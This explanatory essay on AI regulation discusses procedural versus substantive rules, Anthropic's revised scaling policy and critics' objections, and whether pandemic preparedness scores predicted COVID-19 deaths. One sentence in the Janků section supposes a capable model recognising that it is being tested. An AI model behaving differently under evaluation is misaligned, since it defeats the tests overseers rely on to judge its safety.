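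A legislature that wants to limit how often an AI hiring tool rejects good candidates needs someone to define a good candidate, choose a test, and find out what error rate a careful company can achieve. New kinds of tool may make all of that out of date. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours requires only a definition of a serious incident, and it can cover types of failure that nobody imagined when the law passed.

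Lawmakers also had company frameworks to copy. Anthropic published the first one for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. By the time California required a framework, most of the companies affected already had one.

Europe's standards have followed the same order so far. EN 18286, the first to appear, sets out how a provider in any industry should organise and check its own work (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). The delayed cybersecurity draft has to give objective criteria for whether a particular safeguard deals with a particular weakness. The document that depended less on how AI systems work was ready first, though two documents are too few to establish a rule.

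### What procedures leave undone

A reporting deadline normally starts when a company learns of an incident, so it does not limit how long detection takes. In the case of the Australian health portal, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and told the government 84 days after it happened. A 72-hour rule would have cut that delay only to 57 days.

A developer can also meet a requirement to publish a safety framework by publishing a weak one. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework would then approve weak precautions. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

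Auditors also need time to prepare. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations able to review its risk reports more widely, and Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by promising to use them. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to get ready. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the first compulsory audits will come after that.

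David Janků, in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, argues that governments need to act earlier. Most current rules rely on tests shortly before release, but a dangerous model can do harm before then if somebody steals it, and a capable one might recognise that it is being tested. He wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development starts. This would address dangers that a reporting duty can't prevent. But officials would have to define those systems before anyone had built one, which requires knowledge they don't need to write procedural rules. The proposed bans on superintelligence raise the same problem of definition.

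### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can adopt a rule much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. People could therefore agree on the response before they agreed on when, or whether, the danger would come.

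Anthropic's policy described the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail but left those for later levels largely undefined, because the company could not yet say what models several generations away would need.

The nearest-term commitment worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards it had promised, including filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

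On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The company now promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, and lists stronger ones that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not binding.

Anthropic gives three main reasons. The first is that risk is hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

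The second reason is that one company may be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The third reason is that governments did not impose the same safeguards on everyone, although Anthropic had expected clear evidence of danger to persuade them to. Anthropic argues that without such rules, a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do useful safety research.

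Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A commitment could make people less safe if it gives a company a reason to avoid finding out how dangerous its models are.

Critics objected most strongly to the broken promise. In the discussion of Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. A third thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up safeguards, the company should say so as loudly as possible and call for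 everyone to pause.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that anyone should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change a lot. He had always hoped that if-then commitments would lead to regulation, and his earlier writing had suggested escape clauses in case competitors ignored them. The first version of the policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky is right that the promise was conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

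Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

The measurement problem will probably remain after the argument about trust is settled. Version 3.0 sets a threshold for AI that can fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR's November study of Anthropic used a different baseline, and not all of the extra speed it found came from AI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Even with internal data, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from well below double to well above it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents, which are much harder to dispute than a score near a threshold.

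Anthropic has adapted by specifying safeguards only for the next level of ability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes this fast, but it also means outsiders can predict very little from the company's promises about how it will handle distant dangers.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths from COVID-19

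Governments can have the right laws, plans and agencies and still perform badly in a crisis. COVID-19 was an unusually good test of this, because researchers had published detailed preparedness scores for each country just before the pandemic began.

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, used 140 questions to rate 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

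The first comparisons of preparedness scores with Covid-19 results found that higher-scoring countries had not done better. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to mid-May 2020. New Zealand did best, though the index had placed it 35th in the world. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths per head by July 2020. The share of people aged 65 or over was a much better predictor, and each extra percentage point went with a death rate about 10% higher.

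Both studies relied on reported deaths. Countries with good laboratories and records count a larger share of their deaths, and they also tend to score well on the index and to have older populations. A well-prepared country could therefore look worse than a badly prepared one that missed most of its deaths.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for this in 183 countries. They used *excess deaths*, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age:

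mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate

Suppose two countries each have 10,000 excess deaths. At American death rates, the first would have had 5,000 because its population is young, and the second would have had 20,000 because its population is old. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are 2 and 0.5, so the first country did four times as badly by this measure.

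Higher scores correlated with slightly more excess deaths before the age adjustment (0.11) and with fewer after it (−0.39). The negative correlation remained after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income, and it was nearly the same with the 2019 scores as with the 2021 scores.

However, the result depends on who estimated the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported deaths. That may be a good reason to distrust the estimates, but readers must still decide which model of uncounted deaths to believe. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, as the GHS Index website acknowledges.

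Assessments of the index after six months and after eighteen months of the pandemic would also have reached opposite conclusions. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.55).

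Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, then analysed islands separately from other places, using the 2019 scores. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score was ten points higher. On islands the score made no difference, and average excess mortality was less than a third as high as elsewhere. Islands could close their borders, which protected them even when their health systems were weak, but the index gave little credit for border closure, although it was the defence that worked best.

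The most recent study found weaker evidence that preparation helped. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that those with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Advanced economies had higher scores and fewer excess deaths, so the score may mostly have measured how rich and well run countries were. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the weaker link doesn't prove that preparation was useless.

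The later studies suggest that preparedness scores carried some information, much of it about how well a country was governed. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the mortality ratio had a correlation of −0.23 with having a national emergency plan and −0.60 with government effectiveness. The United States had more capacity on paper than any other country, but 40 of 57 high-income countries had a lower mortality ratio. U.S. states followed different strategies, early rules slowed the spread of testing, and officials gave mixed messages.

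An index of AI readiness would probably count safety frameworks, agencies and reporting laws, since those are easy to observe. The evidence from COVID-19 is a reason to give more weight to whether officials can decide quickly and get people to comply.

### Investments that pay off either way

*Planning and Preparedness*, a paper from the American policy institute RAND, says that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. It asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies now, whether or not a new risk from AI appears. It lists no answers, but the experience of the past few years suggests some.

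A regulator that employs engineers who understand AI can immediately put them to work on hiring tools and medical software. A system for reporting incidents is useful for ordinary failures, and better computer security protects a company from human hackers as well as from its own AI agents. The Asilomar rules were also useful in this way, because they taught researchers basic laboratory safety.

An investment is strictly "no regret" only if its everyday benefits cover its cost. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on a team that investigates AI failures. If the team prevents $12 million of ordinary losses a year, it is worth having even if no new danger ever comes. If it prevents only $6 million, it has to make up the other $4 million by preventing losses from a new danger. If it could prevent a $400 million loss from that danger, the government would need to think the danger had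 at least a 1% chance of occurring each year. Few people who follow AI would put the chance of a serious new failure that low, so the team is probably a good investment even though it isn't strictly "no regret".

Even these investments have lead times. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, so somebody has to start training the auditors now.
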